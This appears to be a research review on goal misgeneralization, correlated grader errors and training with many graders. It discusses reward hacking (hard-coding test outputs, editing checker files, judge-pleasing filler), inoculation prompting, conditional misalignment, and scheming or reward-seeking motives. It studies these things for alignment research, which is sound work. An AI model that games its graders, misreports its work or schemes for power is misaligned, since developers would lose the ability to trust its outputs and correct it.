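*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a proxy may survive training even if it calls for different behaviour from the goal in a few levels. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and α is the share of such levels, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. If training can stop at any agent within ε of the best possible return, it can stop at this one when α is no larger than ε. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner can still earn 99% of the available reward.

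The paper's remedy is to choose levels by regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the return the agent gets there. The corner-seeking mouse's regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when it isn't. Searching for high-regret levels therefore finds those where the proxy and the goal differ, even if nobody has thought of the proxy. The paper proves that an agent within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best return on any mixture of the levels.

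In the experiments, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced mice that went to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a maze where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% of levels with the cheese away from the dish was enough. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels had the cheese outside the corner. The most advanced method makes edited copies of useful levels. When the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level, it worked at every proportion they tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

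Without that information, the same method did worse than ordinary training in a game about keys and chests, where the agent rarely happened to get a high return and so underestimated the highest return possible. The methods also can't select separating levels that never occur, unless their edits create some.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct on the separating levels. This is true when the goal is a coin, but a grader that overrates confident answers gives wrong scores in exactly the cases where confidence and correctness diverge, so training on more of those cases would strengthen the proxy. Training on separating cases also would not remove a reward-seeking motive, because that motive fits the reward on every training level.

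Training on a second reward function that shares a feature with the first may also strengthen an agent's preference for that feature. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then retrained most of them on a second object. They tested 108 agents on pairs of objects. When the two goals shared a feature, such as a red cross followed by a black cross, the agents valued that feature more than if only the second goal had included it. They also valued the second goal's new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. These small networks learned one goal after the other, so the result may not apply to training that mixes reward functions in a single stage.

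### Errors that graders have in common

Language-model graders share biases that nobody designed. In Hou and colleagues' data, for example, both Gemma and Qwen favoured longer answers. Such a bias can be harmful even if it usually correlates with quality. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. When all stochastic policies are possible, this almost never holds for two reward functions that rank policies differently.

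Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply the division into shared and individual parts to graders' errors. Each grader's score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and the error is c + uᵢ. If the parts are independent, averaging J graders leaves an error with variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

More graders shrink only the second term. If the errors of any two graders have correlation ρ, then J graders are worth

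J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As J grows, this approaches 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a mean correlation of 0.391 between nine language-model judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole set. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling product data, used 21 judge configurations that were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from another family helps more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

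Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate may be too low because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge's scores looks like an error shared by all four.

Comparing the graders with one another can't reveal an error they all share. If every grader gives an answer 0.9, its true quality may be 0.9, or it may be 0.5 with every grader scoring it 0.4 too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores are the same in both cases, so finding the shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

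Training against such graders follows the same pattern. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting the grader's errors, but don't eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but the language model could still exploit errors that every member made.

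Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. The reward came from the probability a language model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the model judged its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

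Averaging the judgments of four models (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo) did not prevent the collapse, because the model had found empty forms of reasoning that most of the judges approved. Drawing one of the four judges at random for each answer, with no cue about which one, would give the same updates on average, so it probably would not have helped either.

In a separate test with the self-judging model, Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer in the judge's prompt for 1% of the questions. This largely prevented the collapse, much as moving 2% of the coins did in CoinRun. In both experiments, a few correctly scored cases were more effective than a large number of ambiguous ones.

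### What a model inherits from its judge

A shared error becomes a fixed proxy only if the trained model carries it over to new cases. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested when this happens. In 814 training runs, they taught two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. Each run trained on 750 questions, and the test used about 750 others.

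The graders included an answer key, five small language models (8 to 13 billion parameters) that judged answers without a reference, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. At their default settings, the small judges accepted many wrong answers, and the trained models hardly learned to abstain. The researchers therefore made the judges stricter, in some runs until they accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

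Llama correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, but the strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of the answers. The judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being right for the Roman Republic, but at this setting it accepted only answers above 0.98. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, none of which were in the training questions. It refused only 1% of present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused.

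To check that the twelve verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changed only those twelve verdicts. With a grader as lenient as the answer key, Llama refused 5% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. With a strict grader, the figures were 31% and 97%, so strictness accounts for some of the loss.

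The other judges rejected mostly the same answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. After training on this vote, Qwen refused to give 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused to give 95%. The researchers did not train on a more lenient majority vote, which would have rejected only two to four of the twelve answers.

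Not every grader error spread in this way. Yue and Vance divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions:

| What the grader did | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Rewarded wrong answers picked arbitrarily | 0.01 |
| Rewarded wrong answers that other judges rejected | 0.09 |
| Rewarded wrong answers that judges generally accept | 0.26 |
| Rewarded long wrong answers | 0.67 |
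| Rejected correct answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

A model can memorise an arbitrary verdict on one question, but that verdict won't help it with the next. A habit based on length or the kind of question carries over, because the model can see both in every new case. Judges are also likely to share errors based on these features, which makes the features good candidates for fixed proxies.

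The trained models often treated different kinds of questions more unequally than their judges did. The judge OLMo would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones, but the Llama models trained with it refused 89% and 5%, respectively. The judges mainly affected which questions the models refused, so the change barely showed in overall refusal rates. Models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally strict random rejections.

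Each run used a single grader or a fixed majority vote, so the study doesn't show what a model learns when the judge changes from question to question. Yue and Vance also tested only short answers, and a single attempt with a different task was inconclusive.

### Inferring one part and keeping the other

An agent can infer rewards and still hold a fixed proxy. The assistant whose graders all like a confident tone might identify each grader's favourite style from a sample answer and earn the full reward of 1, while writing confidently for every grader. If a new grader preferred an unfamiliar style and disliked confidence, the assistant might adapt its style but still write confidently.

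Even an agent that generalises by Bayes' rule can behave like this. Suppose the training graders' weights on confidence follow a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and variance v, and a new grader has a weight of −0.8. The prompt contains n scored samples that isolate the effect of tone, with an average of −0.8 and a noise variance of 0.25. The assistant's estimate of the weight is then

(0.25 × 0.8 − 0.8nv) / (0.25 + nv)

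This becomes negative only when n is greater than 0.25/v. With v = 0.25, the assistant needs two samples to learn that confidence lowers its score. With v = 0.01 it needs 26, and with v = 0.0001 it needs 2,501. If the training graders never differed in how they scored tone, v is zero and no number of samples will change the estimate.

Tests with held-out graders can miss a proxy of this kind. If the held-out grader also rewards confidence, the assistant will score well and seem to infer rewards in general. Developers need some scores whose errors come from a different source, such as a test suite or an answer key, though these can be faulty too. In one of Yue and Vance's datasets, the answer key rejected 37–39% of the answers that an audit counted as right, because it accepted only certain wordings. Llama models trained on that key refused 70% of new questions and earned less reward than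 the untrained model.

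## How a language model can tell which grader is scoring it

Unlike Yue and Vance, developers of general-purpose language models use many graders in the same training run. A model can then get more reward by adapting to each grader, if it can tell which one applies.

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical mixture of mathematics, chat, code and translation tasks. Code earns a reward for passing tests, and translations get half their score from word overlap with a reference translation and half from a reward model. The paper's own system picks a grader for each query from a library. If no grader in the library fits, a language model downloads a suitable reward model or writes a scoring program. When one general reward model scored every task, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 60.5% to 11.3%. With a grader selected for each query, it rose to 73.6%.

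A model may struggle to learn from several graders even when it can easily tell the tasks apart. Cai and colleagues mixed mathematics and chat prompts in each training batch, and the model did worse in each domain than one trained on that domain alone. The two rewards often pushed the same weights in opposite directions. Removing these conflicts separately in each module of the network raised average scores by 4.3 points for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen.

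### Counting environments

In this kind of training, an environment combines a supply of tasks with a way to score them. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) and *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison et al., 2025) provide programs that generate unlimited puzzles and problems, each with its own verifier. *EnvFactory* (2026) builds software tools for a model to operate. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes two larger collections, AWM and daVinci-Env. NVIDIA reported using 21 environments in one stage of training its Nemotron 3 Super model, and *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives a figure for its software engineering environments.

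| Collection | Environments | What each one contains |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super, joint stage | 21 | A type of task with its scoring |
| EnvFactory | 85 | Tools that act on stored data |
| Reasoning Gym | Over 100 | A problem generator and a verifier |
| RLVE | 400 | A problem generator and a verifier |
| AWM | Over 1,000 | A database that the model uses through tools |
| GLM-5, software only | Over 10,000 | A software problem with tests |
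| daVinci-Env | Over 45,000 | A working copy of a software project |

These figures count different things. Each RLVE environment has its own definition of a correct answer. GLM-5's software environments all apply much the same rule, that the repaired program must pass certain tests it failed before and keep passing others. We could count these as 10,000 reward functions or as one, and a model that always tried to pass the tests would do well on all of them.

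Zeng and colleagues trained models on up to 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Accuracy on the new environments rose consistently with the number of training environments. But the prompts state the task, for example to sort some numbers in ascending order, so the models could see what would be rewarded. The improvement is therefore evidence of better reasoning, not of an ability to infer hidden rewards.

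The same is true of most transfer in Reasoning Gym. Training on algorithmic problems raised a small model's accuracy on algebra from 23.8% to 52.9%. On ARC puzzles, where the solver must infer an unstated rule from examples, training on algebra or games lowered accuracy from 6.5% to just over 4%. These scores are too low to support a firm conclusion, but they don't suggest that practice with stated rules teaches a model to infer unstated ones.

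The number of separately built environments may matter less than how developers use them. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) creates new environments by feeding the output of one into another, and with 50 original environments it matched training on 300 individual ones. *EnvFactory* reports diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, but this is weak evidence because the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10.

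### Cues that remain when the score is hidden

Since the model doesn't normally see its score, it can only identify its grader from other cues.

The most direct cue is a description of the grader in the prompt. The developer chooses what it reveals, and it can work for any new grader that can be described in words, if the model has learned to use such descriptions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one-digit addition. A user proposes an answer, and Qwen2.5-7B has to say whether it is correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earns 1, while accepting it earns s, which measures how much the grader favours agreement with the user. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated its value. At test time, the prompt described a grader with s = 0, stricter than any in training.

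Models trained with the correct description had a false agreement rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the description and 47.6% for models trained with randomly assigned descriptions. The latter two groups may not have improved because they had no useful information about s. If the values of s are evenly spread, their average is 1, so a model that doesn't know s earns the same on average whether it accepts or rejects a wrong answer. A model that uses the description can earn an average of 1.125 by accepting wrong answers only when s is above 1.

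This is a small incentive, and three of the nine runs failed to learn to use the description. Extrapolating to the new grader was also easy, because rejecting wrong answers already earned the most for every s below 1 and the model only had to continue that pattern.

In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate politically slanted articles, with each prompt stating the slant. When the prompt then asked for unbiased writing, the model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the slant stated. The original model was even-handed in 82.0% of cases, so stating the slant prevented only part of the decline.

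Visible tests can show how a grader works, including its mistakes, more precisely than a sentence describing it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) sets arithmetic puzzles whose prompts contain the file that checks the answer, and a model can cheat by changing that file. A model that has learned to read tests can also read unfamiliar ones, so this skill should carry over to new graders with visible tests, but it is useless when the tests are hidden.

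The form of a task is a weaker cue. A Sudoku grid suggests a program that checks rows and columns, and a request for a poem suggests a reward model. But form may not reveal what a particular reward model favours. Prompts may look identical even when one developer's reward model favours long poems and another's favours short ones. A language model that has memorised which grader goes with which form will also be wrong when a familiar-looking task comes with a new grader.

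Models can tie their behaviour to incidental details of a prompt's format. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary chat and code with security flaws. Training on such code alone can make a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. When insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave such answers less than 0.4% of the time under normal conditions, but 25% of the time when the prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string. This model learned by imitation, without a grader, but a model trained with several graders could form the same kind of link between format and behaviour.

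Tools let a model gather evidence during an episode, much as RL² uses its past rewards. A coding model can run its program, read the error message and try again. This can work with an unfamiliar grader, provided the tool's output is related to the score, though the relation may be loose. In one set of coding problems in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025), a program counts as correct only if it passes the test in the prompt and two hidden tests. RLVE deliberately removes this cue. Its environments can run programs to check an answer, but the model has to solve the problem without tools.

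Pretraining gives the model expectations about graders before reinforcement learning begins. If its training text included many benchmarks, for example, the model may expect a mathematics problem to be graded by exact matching. Such expectations can help with new graders, but they mislead the model when a grader is unusual. Researchers at Anthropic fine-tuned pretrained models on synthetic documents about reward hacking. The models then hacked more or less often, depending on the documents, and the change often persisted through later training.

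### Stated, guessable and unguessable criteria

Developers control many of these cues. If the prompt states whether the grader wants formal or casual writing, the writing assistant can follow that instruction without inferring which grader is scoring it. If the only cue is a greeting that reliably indicates the grader, the assistant can get more reward by using the greeting to guess the grader. If nothing in the prompt is related to the grader, guessing doesn't help, and the assistant can only maximize its mean reward across graders.

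Reinforcement learning favours guessing the grader's criteria when they are hidden but the prompt contains useful evidence about them. A single rubric can contain some criteria that are easy to guess and others that are impossible.

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with hidden rubrics. A larger language model read about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and wrote questions about them, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Llama saw only the question. A separate judge model, which was not updated during training, saw the relevant passage and the rubric, and gave points for each criterion. The reward was the share of the available points that the answer earned. Llama wrote 32 answers to each question, and the training update compared their scores under the same rubric.

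Suppose a question asks why a turbine blade failed. The rubric gives 4 points for the cause, 3 for mentioning a limitation of the tests, and 3 for a temperature that appears only in the document. The model may know enough engineering to work out the cause. It can earn the points for a limitation by routinely mentioning one. It cannot infer the temperature, so this criterion gives it no reason to think harder about the grader.

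After training, the model earned 71.7% of the available points on held-out questions and improved on four reasoning benchmarks from outside the documents. These results don't measure how much it inferred about each rubric, because one language model wrote all the rubrics and a habit such as using precise terminology could earn points on many of them. Bhattarai and colleagues expect the model to transfer general behaviours, such as precision and step-by-step justification, more than facts. Researchers could measure inference by testing the model on pairs of similar questions whose rubrics reward different things.

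A prompt can also state criteria that conflict with the grader's. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems in which one test expected a slightly wrong answer, so a correct program failed that test and earned no reward. The prompt listed all the tests, so the model could earn the full reward by writing a program that just returned the expected outputs. This training reinforces passing the tests over following the problem statement.

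### Telling the model that the flawed behaviour is acceptable

Inoculation prompting makes the instructions agree with the flawed training signal. During training, developers add text to the prompt that requests the flawed behaviour or describes it as acceptable in this setting. They remove that text when they use the model. They hope that a model which cheated because it was asked to won't learn to cheat without being asked.

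Wichers and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning models on examples of bad behaviour. In one experiment, every solution in the training data cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. Adding an instruction to write code that works only for that test made the trained model cheat less and solve more problems once the instruction was removed. With two of the four instructions, the trained model did better than the original model. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come simply from changing the prompt between training and testing.

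The method also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour in the original model were usually better at preventing the model from learning it. But small differences in wording could matter a lot. In the sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

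Developers need to know about the bad behaviour in advance to describe it. The description may also need to be very detailed. For one complex kind of misbehaviour, *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* found only one prompt that eventually worked, and that prompt borrowed heavily from the instructions used to generate the training data. Wichers and colleagues also saw preliminary signs that longer training weakens the protection.

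Their experiments did not include reinforcement learning, but others have since tried it. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time when the prompt pointed out the loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed that text. The results of the spillway experiments were more mixed. A prompt that told Llama exactly how to cheat led to almost no cheating at test time, but with the best prompt that gave general permission to cheat, Llama still cheated about 50% of the time. The specific prompt already produced much more cheating before reinforcement learning started, so training had less to change. However, developers who can describe a particular form of cheating can probably also detect and penalise it.

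The same experiments tested another way of using the prompt. The researchers first used examples to train the model to pursue a high score unless told that it already had full marks. During reinforcement learning, they told the model in the prompt that it didn't yet have full marks. At test time, they promised it full marks whatever it wrote, and it cheated about 10% of the time. Without the initial examples, it cheated about 100% of the time. The comparison with inoculation prompting isn't entirely fair, because this approach added training before reinforcement learning. All the coding problems were also flawed, so the experiments didn't test whether any of the methods preserved useful learning.

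A model that behaves well without the inoculation prompt may still misbehave when something in its input resembles that prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that related system prompts easily brought back the suppressed behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that leads a model to adopt the persona of Hitler, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the trained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With the training instruction they nearly always did, and they also did so at a substantial rate with an instruction that meant the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

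Training a model on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning, reduced this problem for GPT-4.1. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time with the original inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. However, Qwen3-32B showed no such improvement in a similar test.

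One possible reason for these failures is that the inoculation prompt usually stays the same throughout training. A model that reacts to a few words in the prompt then does as well as one that uses the prompt's meaning. Harris and colleagues changed the description whenever the grader changed, so their model could get more reward by using the description's meaning.

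## What an agent that infers rewards may be motivated by

Harris and colleagues' model adapted its answers to a description of its grader. This is evidence that the model can tailor its answers to a grader, but a model could do that for quite different reasons.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, compares trained models to engineers who design widgets. One engineer wants to make good widgets. Another wants good performance reviews for their own sake, and a third wants good reviews to get a raise and buy a nicer house. All three may know exactly what the reviewers look for, and they may all design the same widgets as long as the reviews are accurate.

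A motive here is the aim that best explains an agent's choices across many situations, including ones it didn't encounter in training. This definition doesn't assume that the agent has feelings. An agent can infer its reward without being motivated by it, as the agents with successor features do.

### Five motives for the same answer

Suppose the writing assistant has trained with many graders and infers from a prompt that the current one rewards short answers with sources. It writes a short answer with sources. At least five motives could explain this:

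- An intent-follower tries to give the person who set the task what that person wants, and treats the grader's apparent criteria as evidence about it.
- A criteria-follower tries to meet whatever standard applies, much as a chess player keeps to the rules without caring who wrote them. The score itself doesn't matter to it.
- A terminal reward-seeker wants a high score for its own sake.
- An instrumental reward-seeker wants a high score as a means to something else.
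- A bundle of habits, such as brevity for customer-service prompts and citations for literature searches, produces the answer without any common aim.

An instrumental reward-seeker's further goal may be harmless. Carlsmith imagines an AI that wants its designers to get raises and knows that high scores will help. The usual worry is about models Carlsmith calls schemers, which seek high scores in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs.

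Real models will probably mix these motives, and some cases are hard to classify. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes an assistant that sincerely tries to help but believes users want whatever earns reward. It would act much like a reward-seeker, but might behave better if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else.

Varied graders also make it harder to distinguish a criteria-follower from a reward-seeker. Carlsmith defines a "specified goal" as, roughly, what earns reward across a wide range of situations while the reward process stays fixed. If training rewards an agent for collecting gold coins, then collecting them is the specified goal. If a thousand graders reward different things, the only description that covers them all may be "whatever this grader rewards", which is close to reward itself. The two motives still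 differ when the agent can edit its own score. A terminal reward-seeker has a reason to do so, but a criteria-follower doesn't, because editing the score doesn't make its answer meet the grader's criteria.

### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model asks which motives training is likely to leave in place. It treats a motive as a pattern of processing in the network and traces the consequences of the actions that the pattern causes:

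action → reward → update that strengthens the pattern → influence on the deployed model → long-term effects

In this model, a pattern is fit if its actions during training lead to its own influence on the deployed model. Redwood Research identifies three families of motives that can be about equally fit but aim at different points along this chain. Fitness-seekers aim at influence in deployment, or at something just before it, such as reward. Schemers want influence as a means to long-term effects. Kludges are collections of aims from earlier in the chain, such as passing tests or pleasing the user, that together happen to score well.

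A fitness-seeker may pursue targets other than reward. It might seek the return on each action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode, so every action has the same return and this agent behaves exactly like one that seeks reward for the whole episode. An influence-seeker instead wants to be the model that developers deploy. It might refuse a high score for obviously bad behaviour, because developers would withdraw a model that behaved that way.

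All these motives can produce the same behaviour in training, so other factors must determine which one emerges. Redwood Research suggests that a single goal for all contexts may have an advantage over a kludge of separate habits, because training reinforces it in more situations. With 1,000 equally common graders, a habit specific to one grader can be reinforced in only 0.1% of episodes, while a pattern that operates under every grader can be reinforced in all of them.

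The model describes little beyond selection. Redwood Research also expects fitness-seeking motives to change during deployment, as an AI reflects on its aims or exchanges notes with other copies of itself, and the chain above does not predict the direction of those changes.

### The argument from variety

These ideas support an argument that training on many graders leads to reward-seeking. It has three premises:

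1. No fixed proxy, such as length or formality, scores well with every grader.
2. Training favours motives that score well with every grader.
3. Reward is the simplest target that does so.

The argument fits the kind of training Cotra considers in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, where human feedback teaches one model many different tasks at once. *Physics of RL*, which studies a mathematical toy model, also hypothesises that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

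A fixed proxy can still score well with every grader if they share a bias, such as scoring a confident tone higher. Even when no single proxy works, a set of habits can earn full marks from every training grader. A new grader would expose these habits, but training by definition includes no new graders. The regression experiments suggest that networks often find a general method before they memorise a long list. However, a general method for working out what a grader rewards is an ability that could serve any of the first four motives on the list above.

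### What an update strengthens

A more basic objection to the claim that training favours certain motives is that an agent trained by reinforcement learning need not have reward as its goal. Carlsmith credits this point to Turner, among others.

Turner's argument starts from the fact that a training update after a high score strengthens the computations that produced the answer. Suppose the assistant wrote briefly because part of the network represented that the customer was in a hurry. The update strengthens the connection between hurried customers and short answers. If no part of the network represented a grader, there is no thought about graders for the update to strengthen.

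Even if training selects for high reward whatever the details of each update, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its environment, training selects equally for agents that want reward, agents that want to reach the goal, and agents that want to reach red things. Human evolution also produced aims different from the one it selected for, since many people use contraception even though evolution favoured those who passed on their genes.

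Varied graders weaken this defence for some motives but not for others. An agent that wants red things loses reward once the goals come in different colours. An agent that wants to serve the person who set the task keeps earning reward as long as the graders reward what that person wants. Turner's argument therefore does little to protect a fixed proxy, but it does show that a motive isn't necessarily reward-seeking just because it scores well with every grader.

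Pretraining weakens the objection further. Unlike a robot trained from random weights, which starts with no concept of a grader, a language model has read about rewards, benchmarks and cheating before its reinforcement learning begins. Early in that training, it may think that the grader will probably look for sources, and a high score can strengthen that thought. Carlsmith adds that developers can detect and penalise many goals that differ from reward. For example, they can put a curious model in a situation where following its curiosity earns nothing. He therefore takes goals close to reward seriously, but insists that the training method alone doesn't settle whether a model will have them.

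A discussion of *Physics of RL* points out that general patterns such as reward-seeking benefit from diverse training only if strengthening them in one environment also strengthens them in others. If learning to guess what a code grader rewards doesn't change how the model writes poems, the model has learned a habit specific to coding rather than general reward-seeking.

### Whether reward is the simplest target

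Wanting to serve whoever set the task is as general a motivation as wanting reward. An agent that wants to serve the task-setter can write briefly for a hurried customer and at length for a researcher, with the same aim in both cases. So the argument that varied training produces reward-seeking agents holds only if reward is simpler, or easier to learn, than the task-setter's intentions.

Carlsmith doubts that differences in simplicity matter much between models that already understand the world well. A capable model needs concepts of reward, honesty and helpfulness whatever its goal, so a goal adds only the complexity of pointing to one of those concepts. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) concepts that could serve as goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each one its own label. If each bit takes up one parameter, pointing to a typical concept uses at most 50 parameters out of a trillion,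 or one in 20 billion. Carlsmith warns that the details of such a calculation would be tricky, but a simpler goal seems to reduce the number of parameters needed by a very small fraction at most.

How familiar a concept is to the model might matter more. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that current models have to understand helpfulness and honesty very early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape the models' motivations. But a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

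"Reward" also covers several targets that would lead to different behaviour. An agent might care about the data that reaches the grader, the grader's rating, or the number that the training software stores. It might want the reward it will actually receive, or the reward it would receive if developers used the episode for training. Only an agent that wants the reward it will actually receive has a reason to get the episode chosen for training. An agent might also care about one fixed reward process, or about whichever process will score its current answer. Carlsmith considers the second more likely, because a model that still pursued last year's criteria would lose reward when the criteria changed. Varied graders create the same pressure within a single training run.

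### Fifty flawed graders in a thousand

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 equally common graders are sound, meaning that they give 1 to the answer the developers intended. The other 50 are flawed. They give 1 to something unintended, such as a program that only returns the outputs the tests expect, and 0 to the intended answer. An intent-follower averages

(950 × 1 + 50 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.95

while a reward-seeker that recognises every flaw averages 1. The sound graders contribute nothing to the difference of 0.05, because both agents earn full marks from them.

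In general, the reward-seeker's advantage is the share of flawed graders multiplied by the reward the intended answer loses with each one. The total number of graders doesn't matter, so one flawed grader in 20 gives the same advantage as 50,000 in a million.

| Training set-up | Intent-follower | Reward-seeker | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 graders flawed | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| The same, but flawed graders give the intended answer 0.6 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 |
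| 9,000 sound graders added | 0.995 | 1 | 0.005 |
| No flawed graders | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Inoculation prompting can also remove the advantage. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that if the developers ask for the exploit, the highest-scoring behaviour is compatible with following their intent. If their prompts covered 30 of the 50 flaws, the intent-follower's average would rise to 0.98. The remaining gap of 0.02 would come from flaws that the developers didn't know about or couldn't describe.

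A real reward-seeker makes mistakes. Suppose it exploits a share d of the flawed graders, but also wrongly suspects a share e of the sound ones and gives them an answer that earns 0. Its average is then

0.95(1 − e) + 0.05d

which is higher than 0.95 only if e is less than d/19. Even if it finds every flaw, it does worse than the intent-follower once it misjudges more than about 5.3% of the sound graders. If it finds half of them, the limit is about 2.6%. When no cue separates flawed graders from sound ones, d and e have to be equal, and the best policy is always to give the intended answer. The flaws therefore favour reward-seeking only if the agent can recognise them fairly reliably.

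An agent can exploit the flaws without wanting reward. An intent-follower with an extra habit for exploiting each of the 50 flawed graders also earns an average reward of 1. If all 50 have the same flaw, such as tests that accept fixed outputs, one habit is enough, and training can reinforce it in 5% of episodes. If every flaw is different, training can reinforce each habit in only 0.1% of episodes, but it can still reinforce a general search for whatever earns reward in 5%. Variety among the flaws may encourage reward-seeking more than variety among the graders does.

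If none of the graders is flawed, the two motives earn the same reward, and the outcome depends on which one the model was already inclined towards and which one is easier to learn. *Physics of RL* calls the second factor learnability. A model that reasons explicitly about reward might discover good strategies sooner and apply what it learned from one task to others, even if it was no better at first. But reasoning about the grader adds words, which lowers the score if the reward penalises length.

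### Exploiting a flaw without wanting reward

Redwood Research reports that current AIs routinely hard-code test cases, train on test sets and play down problems in order to score well. This behavior doesn't establish that the models are motivated by reward. A model that hard-codes the expected outputs may be motivated by passing the tests, may have a narrow coding habit, or may have misunderstood the task. The reward hacking that became familiar in 2025 largely consisted of models finding unintended ways to satisfy the stated test. It would be better evidence of a motivation for reward if a model consistently chose a higher recorded score over a finished task when it couldn't have both.

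Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, also distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can learn to skip difficult tests without reasoning about how its reward arises, and a reward-seeker can behave well without hacking. But they expect models that hack in sophisticated and general ways to be reward-seekers more often. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) found that language models often learned to exploit flaws in four environments without being instructed to. Flawed rewards can therefore teach exploitation, but the models could have had any of several motives for it.

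A model's written reasoning doesn't conclusively show what motivates it either. A model that writes "this should get a high reward" may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, and a model that never mentions a grader may still act on its beliefs about one.

### Why more graders may not remove reward-seeking

Moving the coin in some training levels weakened the CoinRun agent's fixed proxy, but no training case can separate reward-seeking from reward in the same way. To penalise reward-seeking, a grader would have to give a low score to the behaviour it scores highest.

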